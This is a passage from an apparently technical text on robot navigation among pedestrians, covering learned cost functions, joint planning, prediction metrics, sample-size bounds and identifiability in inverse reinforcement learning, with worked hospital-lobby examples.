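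One example from Zhou and colleagues casts doubt on the expectation that a single angle is easier to interpret than millions of weights. As a car makes room for another to merge, its driver's estimated angle rises to about 135°, which they interpret as strong altruism. At that angle cos α is negative, so the formula describes a driver who wants to be worse off. Their stated prior, which allows only angles from 0° to 90°, would also have ruled out this estimate. They leave pedestrians and cyclists to future work.

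## Planning with a learned cost and testing the result

A learned cost function describes how people choose their paths, but a robot still needs a way to choose its own path. The table lists three ways to use the learned cost.

| Use | What the robot minimises | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Planning around people | Its own cost, given predictions of where people will be | Light traffic, and robots whose body or task is unlike a person's |
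| Imitation | The learned human cost | Machines that a person drove during the demonstrations |
| Joint planning | A shared cost of everyone's paths, including its own | Crowds in which people make room |

Kim and Pineau's wheelchair is well suited to imitation because an expert drove the same machine, so the demonstrations already reflect its speed and turning limits. Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018) observe in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* that much of the other work on learned pedestrian costs assumes a robot has to behave like a person to be socially acceptable.

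In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) used two robots, weighing 24.5 and 227 kilograms, and limited both to 0.3 metres per second for safety. That is less than a quarter of normal walking speed, so neither robot could follow a cost function that favours 1.34 metres per second.

The learned trade-offs may also be wrong for a robot. Suppose a robot crosses the lobby from the earlier example, and two visitors stand where the parked robots stood. With the weights fitted to walkers, route B has a cost of 20.49 and route C has a cost of 21.41, so the robot would pass close to one visitor to save 3 metres. Those weights include people's dislike of walking, which does not apply to a robot, and a hospital might well prefer the longer route.

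### Planning around predicted people

Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, used a maximum entropy model to predict how people move and gave the robot a separate objective that balances its time to the goal against disruption to pedestrians. They learned the human cost from laser tracks of people indoors, which Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, describes as covering weeks of movement. The learned cost depends on features of the surroundings, so the model can also make predictions after someone moves the furniture or in another building.

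To plan around someone, a robot needs to know where she is likely to be at each moment. The forward pass already computes this. Learning needs only the total for each cell, but a planner can keep a separate map for each time step. With several possible goals, it computes one set of maps per goal and averages them:

P(person in cell s at time t) = Σ P(goal | path so far) × P(cell s at time t | goal), summed over the goals.

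In the earlier example, the woman in the lobby had an 86% probability of heading for the pharmacy and a 14% probability of heading for the café. Suppose a robot has to cross in front of the pharmacy door. If she is going to the pharmacy, the chance that she will be in its way is 50% if it crosses at once and 10% if it waits two seconds. If she is going to the café, they will not meet.

| Robot's plan | Time to goal | Chance of hindering her |
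|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 8 s | 43% |
| Wait, then cross | 10 s | 8.6% |
| Go around | 14 s | 0% |

A simple objective is the travel time plus λ times the chance of hindering the woman, where λ is the number of seconds the robot should give up to avoid a hindrance that would otherwise be certain. The robot crosses at once if λ is below 5.8 seconds, waits if it is between 5.8 and about 47, and goes around if it is higher. Recordings of walkers help to predict where she will go, but they do not determine λ, because the hospital has to decide how much the robot's time is worth compared with hers.

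Adding time makes the search larger. On the floor with 2,400 cells, planning ten seconds ahead in half-second steps gives 48,000 combinations of cell and time, and the robot may have to replan several times a second. An approximation that takes less computation is to plan on a map without time, check where the path would probably meet someone, raise the cost there and plan again.

Ziebart and colleagues report a quantitative improvement from their approach. Its main limitation is that it predicts people's movements from the surroundings without considering the robot's plan, so a person's predicted path is the same whether the robot waits or drives straight at them.

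### The freezing robot problem

A robot that plans around people's predicted paths can get stuck when those paths leave no gap wide enough for it. Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 2.4 metres wide. Each takes up half a metre, and they are evenly spaced, which leaves three gaps of about 47 centimetres. The robot needs 70 centimetres, so it stops, even if it predicts both paths perfectly. Yet it could get through if one of them moved over by 23 centimetres, as most people would on seeing it.

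*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) examines this "freezing robot" problem, which arises once the surroundings are complex enough and gets worse with uncertainty. If each person independently has a 30% chance of blocking a path, the path is clear 17% of the time with five people and 3% of the time with ten. Researchers therefore tried to predict each person more accurately, or kept the assumed uncertainty artificially low. Trautman and Krause argue that the robot in the corridor stops because it assumes nobody will react to it, and that the individual predictions and their uncertainty have little to do with freezing.

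Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, therefore plan for everyone jointly. They first model the path of each person and of the robot separately, then multiply the probabilities by a factor for every pair at every moment:

P(joint trajectory) ∝ Π P(path of each agent alone) × Π (1 − α exp(−d/2h²)).

The distance between the two agents at that moment is d, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly closeness lowers the probability. Joint trajectories in which two agents come close are therefore improbable. The robot finds the most probable joint trajectory, takes the next step of its own part of it, and then recomputes. The negative logarithm of this formula is a joint cost, much like the one Kretzschmar and colleagues use, but Trautman and colleagues chose the pairwise term by hand instead of learning it from demonstrations.

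Researchers tested the method in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, with five to thirty people present who had been given no instructions. Over about three months they attempted around 800 runs of 6 metres each and completed 488. When the joint planner modelled several possible goals for each person, it performed about as well as a human operator steering the robot, at densities near one person per square metre. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. The dynamic window approach, which Kim and Pineau also used as a baseline, failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

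This is unusually good evidence for joint planning, because the crowd was real and the trial was large. However, an operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably influenced how people moved. People also had to notice the robot, and they hardly saw the first version in crowds above 0.3 people per square metre, so the researchers gave it camera arms, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

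People may also see a robot and still not make room for it. Stratton and colleagues had pairs of people build towers of blocks in a space 3.5 metres square while a robot drove between the tables. They measured *responsibility*, which is positive when someone's movement helps avoid a future collision, zero when it makes no difference, and negative when it makes the collision more direct.

| Site and robot | Robot towards people | People towards robot |
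|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 24.5 kg | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Toulouse, 227 kg | 0.18 | 0.02 |

At both sites, the robot did significantly more to avoid collisions than the people did. In Michigan, people on average moved slightly towards a collision. Stratton and colleagues suspect that the smaller robot there was easier to ignore, but the sites also differed in culture and in the participants' ages. CoHAN, one of the predictors they tested, plans jointly for people and the robot and assumes that they share the effort equally. In Michigan, its average displacement error was 1.51 metres, worse than the 1.44 metres from assuming that everybody stood still. In Toulouse, its error was 0.95 metres, well below the 1.25 metres from the same assumption.

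Joint planning is therefore a reasonable choice where people usually make room for the robot, as in the cafeteria. A robot that counts on their cooperation may get in the way where people are busy and short of space.

### Planning for the effect of movements and signals

A robot can also influence what people do. Che and colleagues studied a person and a robot whose paths cross at right angles, so one has to let the other go first. The robot can show its intention by slowing down, or it can send a vibration to a device the person wears.

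The model of the person has two modes, one where the person has priority and one where the robot does. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is used to fit separate weights for each mode, on features such as speed, acceleration, closeness to the robot and stepping in front of it. The robot has a separate objective that combines its own progress, the person's effort, safety and a fixed penalty for each signal, because too many signals would be annoying.

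The person's path and the robot's path depend on each other. To avoid an endless chain of guesses, Che and colleagues assume that the person can foresee the robot's next few seconds and responds as well as she can. For each movement it considers, the planner calculates how her response would change. Predictions like those of Ziebart and colleagues leave out this change. The assumption is plausible over a three-second horizon, but not if she isn't paying attention to the robot, for example because she is looking at her phone.

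Which mode she is in depends on what she believes the robot will do. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that it will let her pass, the model has her behave as though she had priority with a probability of 80%. Movements and signals both change this belief by Bayes' rule. A signal is strong evidence at first, but fades over time. If both intentions are equally likely beforehand and the robot's movement is left aside, her belief in the signalled intention t seconds later is

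(A exp(−t/M) + 1)/(A exp(−t/M) + 2),

where A sets the strength of the signal and M how slowly it fades. With A = 8 and M = 3 seconds, the belief is 90% at once, 80% after three seconds and 58% after nine.

The planner finds the best movement for each possible signal and for no signal, then picks the best combination. Suppose a misunderstanding wastes four seconds and a signal carries a one-second penalty. If the person has no idea what the robot will do, she guesses wrong half the time, for an expected loss of two seconds. A signal that cuts the chance of a wrong guess to 10% lowers the total to 1.4 seconds, so the robot should send it. If the robot has already slowed down enough to make her 80% sure, the expected loss without a signal is only 0.8 seconds, and the robot should not signal.

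Che and colleagues trained the human model on four people, who each made 64 crossings in each mode and knew in advance whether the robot would give way. In a separate user study, participants found the robot's plans easier to understand, made less effort and trusted the robot more than when it only avoided collisions. Hospital visitors will not be wearing the vibrating device used in the study, although a light or sound could replace it. The study also involved only one person at a time, and the model assumes that this person is willing to cooperate.

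### Scoring predictions on new people

Before using a learned cost in a robot, the modeller should test its predictions on people who were not in the training data. The natural first score is the average log-likelihood of their paths, since fitting maximises the same quantity on the training paths. Suppose 40 new people cross the lobby, and 10 take route A, 20 take B and 10 take C. The fitted model scores −1.05 per walk, compared with −1.10 for a model that gives each route a probability of one third. The fitted model is better, but the geometric mean of its probabilities for the chosen routes is only about 5% higher.

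The modeller should then compare the average features. These match on the training data by construction, so only new data can reveal a mismatch. The 40 people walked an average of 12.25 metres and had an average of 1.0 close passes, whereas the model predicts 12 metres and 1.1 passes. In a sample of 40, chance typically moves these averages by about 0.27 metres and 0.11 passes, so the differences give no reason to change the model. Unlike a likelihood, a larger mismatch would show which feature needs attention.

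Many predictors do not give probabilities for whole paths, so comparisons between them usually rely on average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE). *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba*, published in 2026, still calls these the two standard metrics. On the ETH scene, its model has an ADE of 0.55 metres and an FDE of 0.85 metres, compared with 0.57 and 0.89 for the best of the eight earlier methods it lists. It is unclear whether an improvement of 2 to 4 centimetres would help a robot plan better.

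Neither metric covers models that predict several paths. These models are commonly scored only on the path closest to what happened. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists this minimum error along with versions that also use the predicted probabilities. The probabilities matter for planning because the robot has to act before it knows which prediction is best. If a model predicts one path to the left of a pillar and one to the right, its minimum error can be near zero even if it gives the correct side a probability of 1%.

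*Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) therefore adds two metrics that evaluate the whole predicted distribution. The first, the Mahalanobis distance, measures the error relative to the predicted spread, so a half-metre miss counts for less when the spread is large. A model could lower this score by always predicting a very large spread, so the second metric measures the spread itself.

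### A baseline that walks straight on

Any learned model should also have to beat the assumption that people keep walking as they are:

position at time t = current position + t × current velocity.

This baseline needs no map, goal or training, but Schöller et al. (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, found that it could outperform state-of-the-art neural networks. They concluded that the networks learned patterns specific to particular places that did not carry over to others, that a pedestrian's earlier movements were irrelevant, and that interactions were too complex to predict.

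The last two conclusions may partly depend on the usual test data. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, point out that people in the ETH and UCY recordings mostly walk in straight segments. They compared the baseline on five scenes from those recordings with Social GAN, a neural network that generates possible paths for a whole group. The network was better in one scene, worse in another and about equal in the other three.

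People walk straight less often in a small room full of tables, but the baseline did well there too. In the tower-building study, the baseline's average error was 1.15 metres in Michigan and 0.93 metres in Toulouse, compared with 1.20 and 1.09 metres for a transformer network trained on pedestrian recordings.

A maximum entropy model should be compared with a baseline that has the same information. If the model is given each person's true destination, a fair baseline predicts that the person walks straight there at a steady speed.

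### How the better score can give the worse plan

Suppose a woman is 5 metres from the point where her path crosses a robot's. She walks at 1.25 metres per second, so she will get there in 4 seconds. The robot needs 4.4 seconds to clear the crossing, so it should wait. One model predicts that she will walk at 1.1 metres per second, and another predicts 1.5. The table shows the scores for both models over 4.8 seconds, in steps of 0.4 seconds.

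| Predicted speed | ADE | FDE | Predicted arrival | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 m/s | 0.39 m | 0.72 m | 4.5 s | Goes first and blocks her |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.65 m | 1.20 m | 3.3 s | Waits and lets her pass |

The model that predicts the slower speed scores clearly better on both metrics, but it makes the robot drive into her path. Displacement error penalizes predicting a person's arrival too early or too late equally, although only one of these errors is dangerous here. A safety margin of half a second would prevent this particular conflict, but the right margin depends on errors in predicted arrival time, which neither metric measures.

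Stratton and colleagues describe the same mistake, in which a robot underestimates someone's speed and wrongly expects to have time to pass in front. To see how often predictions with similar ADE differ in this way, they grouped predictions into ADE bands 5 centimetres wide. Even among predictions with a low ADE, errors in speed and directness varied widely.

Conversely, a large displacement error hardly mattered for the robot's plan in one of Che and colleagues' examples. The model predicted that a person would pass an obstacle on one side, and he passed it on the other, but both paths went behind the robot. After two seconds he had committed to a side, and the new predictions matched his path.

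### Trials with people who can react

A recording cannot show how people would respond to a robot. *Group-based Motion Prediction for Navigation in Crowded Environments* (2021) tests its planner both among people who follow their recorded paths and among simulated people who react by the ORCA rule. In a replay, people never move aside for the robot, which makes the task unrealistically hard. Simulated people can yield too readily. Poddar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, among simulated people following ORCA, an agent that avoided nobody was safer than one that followed ORCA itself, because the others got out of its way.

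A trial with real people should therefore keep the planner the same and change only the predictor. Poddar and colleagues did this with a self-balancing robot in a space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres. In the cooperative condition, three people and the robot crossed between the corners. In the aggressive condition, one person walked straight ahead without avoiding the robot. In the distracted condition, one person suddenly turned back. The table shows the ADE and FDE in metres.

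| Predictor | Cooperative | Aggressive | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social GAN, 20 samples | 0.26/0.39 | 0.28/0.42 | 0.35/0.53 |
| Social GAN, 1 sample | 0.36/0.58 | 0.39/0.64 | 0.50/0.83 |
| Constant velocity | 0.39/0.64 | 0.33/0.54 | 0.46/0.75 |

The network with 20 samples had the smallest errors throughout, but the robot was not significantly safer or faster with it in any condition. The way the errors were scored may be one reason. For the recordings and the simulation, Poddar and colleagues plotted the smallest error among the samples. If the table uses the same rule, the network's errors are smaller partly because the best of its 20 predictions was picked afterwards, which the robot could not do.

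The trial was also small, with 20 runs per predictor in the cooperative condition and 10 in each of the others. A robot that comes too close in 10% of encounters has a 35% chance of never doing so in ten runs, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the predictors were equally good. Participants told the researchers informally that the robot felt safer and more comfortable with the network, but the closest distance and the time to the goal didn't measure these impressions.

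Stratton and colleagues ran a much larger trial, with 80 people in the final data. Participants worked in pairs alongside the robot five times, with a different predictor each time, and the order was balanced across pairs. The researchers measured how many goals the people and the robot reached per second and how smoothly and directly everyone moved. They also asked participants about workload and discomfort.

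At both sites, lower prediction error was associated with lower productivity for the people and for the team as a whole. It was also associated with smoother walking, but not with less reported discomfort. Team productivity was higher with the robot that ignored people than with robots using either of the predictors designed to model cooperation, but participants were more uncomfortable around it than around the robot that used the transformer. People moved faster when the robot took less direct paths, so part of the robot's gain in efficiency came from slowing people down.

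The study is strong evidence that ADE alone is a poor way to choose a robot's predictor for tight spaces. The evidence may be weaker for faster robots in open spaces. At 0.3 metres per second, the robot in the study could travel at most 1.4 metres in the 4.8 seconds that the models predicted, so it had few ways to use a good prediction.

Similarly, in *SICNav-Diffusion* (2025), the predictor that gave the best navigation did not consistently have the lowest prediction errors. That predictor forecasts everyone's movements jointly, which may help planning more than a few centimetres of accuracy per person. *SICNav-Diffusion* also reports that, with one of the other controllers, people kept away from the robot because they were running from it, and so warns against treating distance as a sign of courtesy.

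*Seeing Beyond the Next Step* (2026) uses ADE to compare the robot's own path with a human's path in the same situation. Its method has both better navigation and the lowest ADE in two scenes, but this doesn't show that accurate prediction goes with better navigation. ADE here measures imitation, and a robot can imitate a person well without predicting anyone else accurately. Anyone comparing ADE between papers should first check whose path it describes.

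The planner matters as well. *FORTE* (2026) tested a system that forecasts which parts of the floor people will occupy, and concluded that prediction alone was not enough for effective planning. Timing made a large difference in one of its scenarios, and a planner that considers where people will be but not when cannot get the timing right, however good the forecast.

Sensor measurements also miss some of what makes people uncomfortable. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026) combined questionnaires with measurements such as the closest distance and the time to a projected collision. The robot sometimes stopped for people during the trials. Some participants took this as hesitation and reported more discomfort.

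## How much data is needed, and what data cannot settle

A fitted cost function can be wrong because the modeller recorded too few paths, because all the paths came from similar situations, or because recorded paths cannot answer the question at all. Recording more paths in the same situations helps only with the first problem. The second requires recording in new layouts, and the third requires an assumption about how people choose.

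### How many paths

Maximum entropy fitting uses the recordings only through their average features, so those averages have to be accurate. Scale each feature to lie between 0 and 1. For one feature and m independent paths, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits the chance of a large error:

P(error in the average ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

With K features, the chance that at least one average is off by ε or more is at most K times as large. This step is the *union bound*. Keeping the total chance of failure below δ requires

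2K exp(−2mε²) ≤ δ, which gives m ≥ ln(2K/δ)/(2ε²).

Ziebart and colleagues mention this argument in their 2008 paper without writing out the formula. For their 22 features, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives ln(880)/0.005, or about 1,360 paths. The table shows other cases at the same confidence.

| Features | Error 0.10 | Error 0.05 | Error 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 220 | 880 | 5,480 |
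| 22 | 340 | 1,360 | 8,470 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 2,120 | 13,250 |

Halving the error takes four times as many paths, but the number of paths needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Each extra feature adds one more chance of failure, which shrinks exponentially as paths accumulate. At an error of 0.05, 139 more paths are enough to compensate for doubling the number of features. Ziebart and colleagues contrast this logarithmic growth with margin-based and action-based models, which rely on techniques that scale linearly with the number of features.

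The bound covers the worst case, so it is often pessimistic. For the 100 walkers in the lobby, it allows errors of 0.74 metres and 0.30 close passes, whereas the actual spread of their paths implies errors of about 0.34 metres and 0.14 passes. For rare behaviour, the error it allows is too large. If 1% of people squeeze between two others who are talking, 1,360 paths contain about 14 cases, but with an error of 0.05 we cannot distinguish that habit from never doing it.

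### From averages to weights

Accurate averages do not guarantee accurate weights. With many paths, the uncertainty of the fitted weights is roughly the inverse of the covariance matrix of the features, divided by m. In the lobby, length and close passes have a correlation of −0.99, so that inverse is large. These are approximate 95% ranges for 100 independent walkers:

| Quantity | Estimate | Range |
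|---|---|---|
| Cost of a metre | 1.43 | 0.6 to 2.2 |
| Cost of a close pass | 3.37 | 1.4 to 5.3 |
| Metres that offset one close pass | 2.36 | 2.2 to 2.6 |

The exchange rate is far more certain than either weight because errors in the two weights tend to move together. A hospital that only wants to know how far people will walk to avoid a robot could stop at 100 paths. But predicting the popularity of route D, which is one metre longer than A with the same number of close passes, requires the cost of a metre itself. Within the range above, D could be 0.11 to 0.53 times as popular as A.

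### Paths from one crowd

These calculations assume independent paths, but people in the same crowd avoid the same obstacles and one another. If one person stops to answer the phone, ten others may walk around that person, and the recording then contains ten detours with one cause.

Suppose the camera records crowds of ten, and the feature values of any two people in a crowd have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the averages is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as for independent paths. By this rough correction, the modeller needs about 5,000 people instead of 1,360. For a strict guarantee, the modeller can apply Hoeffding's inequality by counting each crowd's average as a single observation, but this requires 1,360 separate crowds, or 13,600 people.

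Repeated recordings of the same people cause a similar problem. The Pittsburgh taxi trips came from only 25 drivers, and the 500 Speedway examples came from 20 tracks. A modeller can measure the effect by refitting the weights many times on random selections of whole recording sessions, and again on random selections of individual paths. If the weights vary much more when whole sessions are selected, the paths are not independent.

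*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives finite-sample guarantees that allow for Markov dependence, in which each observation depends on the one before. That covers successive steps of a walk, but people in a crowd also influence one another, which is a different kind of dependence.

### Two routes and many answers

Suppose building work had closed route C while the camera was recording, and of 80 people, 30 took A and 50 took B. As with the graph that left out route C, only one equation remains:

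θ_close − 2θ_length = ln(50/30) = 0.51.

Any weights on this line reproduce the recorded shares exactly. When C reopens, however, its popularity relative to B is exp(θ_close − 3θ_length), which on this line equals exp(0.51 − θ_length). The predictions differ widely:

| Cost of a metre | Cost of a close pass | C relative to B | Share taking C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 1.7 | 51% |
| 0.51 | 1.53 | 1.0 | 38% |
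| 1.43 | 3.37 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 3.00 | 6.51 | 0.08 | 5% |

A robot that uses the weights in the top row would expect half the visitors on C, and might wait for them somewhere else. Data from a million more walks along A and B would make the 0.51 accurate to two decimal places but would not rule out any row of the table.

Fitting programs rarely report this ambiguity, because most include a penalty on the size of the weights (*regularisation*). A light penalty on the squared weights picks the point on the line closest to zero, which is −0.20 per metre and 0.10 per close pass. A penalty on the absolute weights gives −0.26 and 0. Both fits imply that people enjoy walking, and the second also implies that they don't mind passing close to robots.

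The result also depends on the units. If the modeller measures length in tens of metres, the same absolute penalty gives costs of 0 per metre and 0.51 per close pass. These imply that people mind robots and ignore distance, though nothing about the walkers has changed. Forbidding negative costs also gives 0 and 0.51, with either penalty. This rules out the absurd answers but still makes C 1.7 times as popular as B, compared with 0.4 times in the full recordings.

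The penalty would work better if it pulled the cost of a metre towards a value measured elsewhere, for example in a building without robots. That measurement would add evidence about the cost of distance, and the equation would then determine the cost of a close pass.

### Changing the layout

The easiest remedy is to move a robot. If the hospital moves the robot that only route A passes, each route has one close pass, and the only difference is that A is 2 metres shorter. With a cost of 1.43 per metre, A would be exp(2.85), or 17 times, as popular as B, and about 19 of the next 20 people would take it. With a cost of zero per metre, people would divide equally, and about 10 would take it. If distance did not matter, the chance of seeing at least 19 on A would be about 1 in 50,000, so the hospital can tell from 20 walks in the new layout whether distance matters, which it cannot tell from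 a million in the old one.

Useful layouts are harder to spot by eye when there are more features. A modeller can simulate walks in each proposed layout with a first guess at the weights and compute the covariance matrix of the features, averaged over the layouts. An eigenvalue near zero means that some combination of weights hardly affects where people go. In the lobby with only A and B, one eigenvalue is exactly zero. Its eigenvector is the direction in which the cost of a close pass rises by 2 for each rise of 1 in the cost of a metre, and changing the weights in this direction leaves the fit unchanged.

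### Places where nobody walks

Suppose none of the 100 people uses a narrow gap behind the reception desk. If 3% of people generally took that route, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none of them in the recordings, so the true share is probably below 3%. The route's cost would then be at least 2.8 higher than B's, equivalent to about 2 metres of walking. The recordings set no upper limit on the extra cost, which could be 3 or 300.

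Ten times as many walks, still with nobody in the gap, would raise the lower limit on the gap's cost by only ln 10 = 2.3. One might reasonably conclude from these walks that people avoid the gap, but the data cannot show how many extra metres they would walk to keep avoiding it. If a door had blocked the gap, the model could estimate the gap's cost only from similar places.

### Costs that cancel

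Even in busy places, different costs can produce the same behaviour. In the lobby, routes A and B share a stretch that costs 11.93 and then fork, with a remaining cost of 9.07 for A and 8.56 for B. Adding 5 to the cost of reaching the fork and subtracting 5 from the cost of leaving it changes the remaining costs to 4.07 and 3.56 but keeps the totals at 21.00 and 20.49, so every route keeps its probability. If the fit returned these altered costs, a map of them would make the approach to the fork look much more unpleasant than it is.

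This is an example of *reward shaping*. The general rule assigns a number Φ to every place and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the cost of each step from s to s′. Along a path, these additions sum to Φ(goal) − Φ(start), which is the same for all paths between the same two points. Reinforcement learning researchers use shaping deliberately to give a program hints without changing which behaviour is best.

Shaping also affects the choice of features. If a feature measures progress as the reduction in distance to the goal at each step, its sum over any path that reaches the goal is the starting distance. This sum is the same for all such paths from a given start, so the feature's weight cancels from the path probabilities and the data cannot determine it.

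Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how large this ambiguity is. They assume that the modeller knows people's choice probabilities π perfectly, as if from unlimited data. For any choice of future costs V(s), there is then exactly one cost function that produces both V and π. In terms of costs, it is

c(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (average of V(s′)) − λ ln π(a | s),

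where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how random people's choices are. Nothing in the observed behaviour restricts V. On the 20-by-30-metre floor, a modeller who wants a separate cost for each of the 9,400 possible steps can measure 7,000 independent choice probabilities. That leaves 2,400 free numbers, one for each cell. A cost function with two or 22 features has far less freedom, but only because the modeller has assumed that the costs take that form.

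*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous positions and movements. It assumes that people choose by the maximum entropy rule, and that the distribution of starting points and the transition probabilities are fixed. Under these assumptions, it proves that two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by shaping and by changes in places that people never visit.

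### When the ambiguity matters

Someone who only wants to predict routes can ignore shaping. It cancels for any start and goal, even after the hospital closes a corridor, as long as the costs of the remaining steps stay the same. It also cancels in the Bayes' rule formula for inferring where a person is going.

The choice between cost functions that fit the same data matters when actions have uncertain results and the probabilities change. In the earlier footbridge example, the bridge costs 0, and crossing at the kerb costs −2 if a driver stops, which happens half the time, and +2 if the pedestrian has to wait. A rival cost function gives crossing at the kerb a cost of 0 whether or not a driver stops. Under both functions, crossing at the kerb costs 0 on average, the same as the bridge, so both predict that half of the pedestrians will use the kerb.

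If a new sign makes drivers stop 90% of the time, the average cost of using the kerb under the original costs falls to 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.6. The original costs then predict that 83% of pedestrians will cross there, while the rival still predicts 50%. Recordings from before the sign cannot show which prediction is right, because pedestrians don't choose whether drivers stop.

Recordings from both periods can. Write x for the cost of crossing when a driver stops and y for the cost when she has to wait. The shares of 50% and 83% give

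0.5x + 0.5y = 0
0.9x + 0.1y = −1.6,

and the only solution is x = −2 and y = 2. Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If people have the same costs in two settings with sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors, their behaviour determines the costs up to a constant.

"Sufficiently different" is also a practical requirement. With stopping rates of 50% and 90%, an error of 0.1 in the difference between the two measured averages becomes an error of 0.25 in x − y. If the sign had raised the stopping rate only to 55%, the same 0.1 would become an error of 2. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the equations are well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data do not cause large errors in the costs.

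Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a reward must be known up to a constant to carry over to new transition probabilities. They also show that the reward can be identified up to potential shaping because of the entropy term. The ambiguity may be larger with other models of randomness, or when people must obey safety constraints.

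### Standing still

In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A model is *weakly identifiable* if behaviour determines people's preferences between whole paths from the same start, and *strongly identifiable* if behaviour also determines the cost of every step, up to a constant. They prove that a maximum entropy model with deterministic movement is always weakly identifiable, because ratios of path probabilities give differences in path cost, as they did in the lobby.

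Strong identifiability depends on how the places connect. On the checkerboard floor, where every step changes colour, adding 1 to the cost of each white cell and subtracting 1 from each black cell changes the cost of all walks with the same start and number of steps by the same amount. Again, letting people stand still solves the problem. Kim and colleagues prove that when people can get from anywhere to anywhere else and the walks are long enough, the costs are strongly identifiable if and only if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. One place to stand still is enough, and a program can check the condition in time proportional to the number of connections.

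Their theorem applies to walks with a fixed number of steps that may end anywhere. Pedestrian models usually require every path to end at a known door. Shaping then cancels even if people can stand still, so the theorem does not remove the ambiguity in a cost map fitted to such paths. Recording where people are after exactly 20 seconds, without conditioning on their destinations, would come closer to its assumptions, but the model would then have to account for why people move at all.

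### Aims and mistakes

All these results assume that the modeller knows how people turn costs into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, but the modeller observes only the person's behaviour. A planner is any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's biases.

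The lobby weights of 1.43 per metre and 3.37 per close pass depend on the assumption that people know how long the routes are. If everyone believes route B is 11 metres long when it is 12, weights of 0.48 and 0.99 also fit the recorded shares exactly. The shares alone therefore cannot distinguish well-informed people who strongly dislike both distance and robots from mistaken people who mind them much less.

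Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this ambiguity has no limit without assumptions about the planner. For any reward function and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The same paths through the lobby could come from people who dislike close passes and are fairly good at avoiding them, or from people who love close passes and are equally bad at getting them. Observing people in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the planner can be wrong in all of them.

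Preferring the simplest explanation of the observed behaviour does not settle what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and they show that some absurd pairs are among the simplest. In one, the reward is always zero and the planner produces the observed behaviour. In another, the person wants only to do whatever she does. Reversing the signs of both a sensible planner and its reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity cannot show whether people like or dislike close passes.

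The rest of their case is weaker. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, but their evidence is informal, such as the difficulty of defining human biases and people's disagreements about what is rational. An absurd explanation still has to contain a program for all of the person's behaviour. If the shortest such program computes that behaviour from her aims and how she pursues them, then the sensible explanation is about as short as the absurd ones. A preference for simplicity would then barely separate them, instead of favouring the wrong answer. The reversed-sign problem would remain, but a single assumption, such as that people do not usually seek out collisions, is enough to remove it.

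Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards, together with enough data, will resolve the remaining ambiguity. People often agree when they judge one another's aims and mistakes, which suggests that they share such assumptions. In the lobby, it may be enough to assume that people believe signs. If the hospital posts the true length of each route, people who already knew the lengths will still split 30%, 50% and 20%, while those who had underestimated the length of B will shift to about 37%, 38% and 25%.

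A known bias can even reveal preferences that rational behaviour would not. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent avoids a hole whatever its preferences, so its movements provide no information about them. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the reward it values more, so its movements reveal its preference.

Inferring pedestrians' costs from their paths depends on assuming the maximum entropy formula, which attributes every departure from the lowest-cost path to chance. If people have a systematic bias, such as following the person in front, the fitted cost function represents that bias as a preference. Collecting more paths makes the estimate of the mistaken weight more precise but does not correct it.

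### Learning from failures

Recordings of good behaviour contain few examples of what people avoid. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, therefore add demonstrations of what not to do. Their method matches the average features of successful paths as usual, but for each feature it also adds

(average in the failures − model's average from the same starting points)/λ

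to the cost weight. If the failures have 1.5 close passes on average, the model 0.5, and λ is 2, this adds 0.5 to the cost of a close pass. Features on which failures and the model agree are left alone, so a path that failed in only one respect does no harm in the others.

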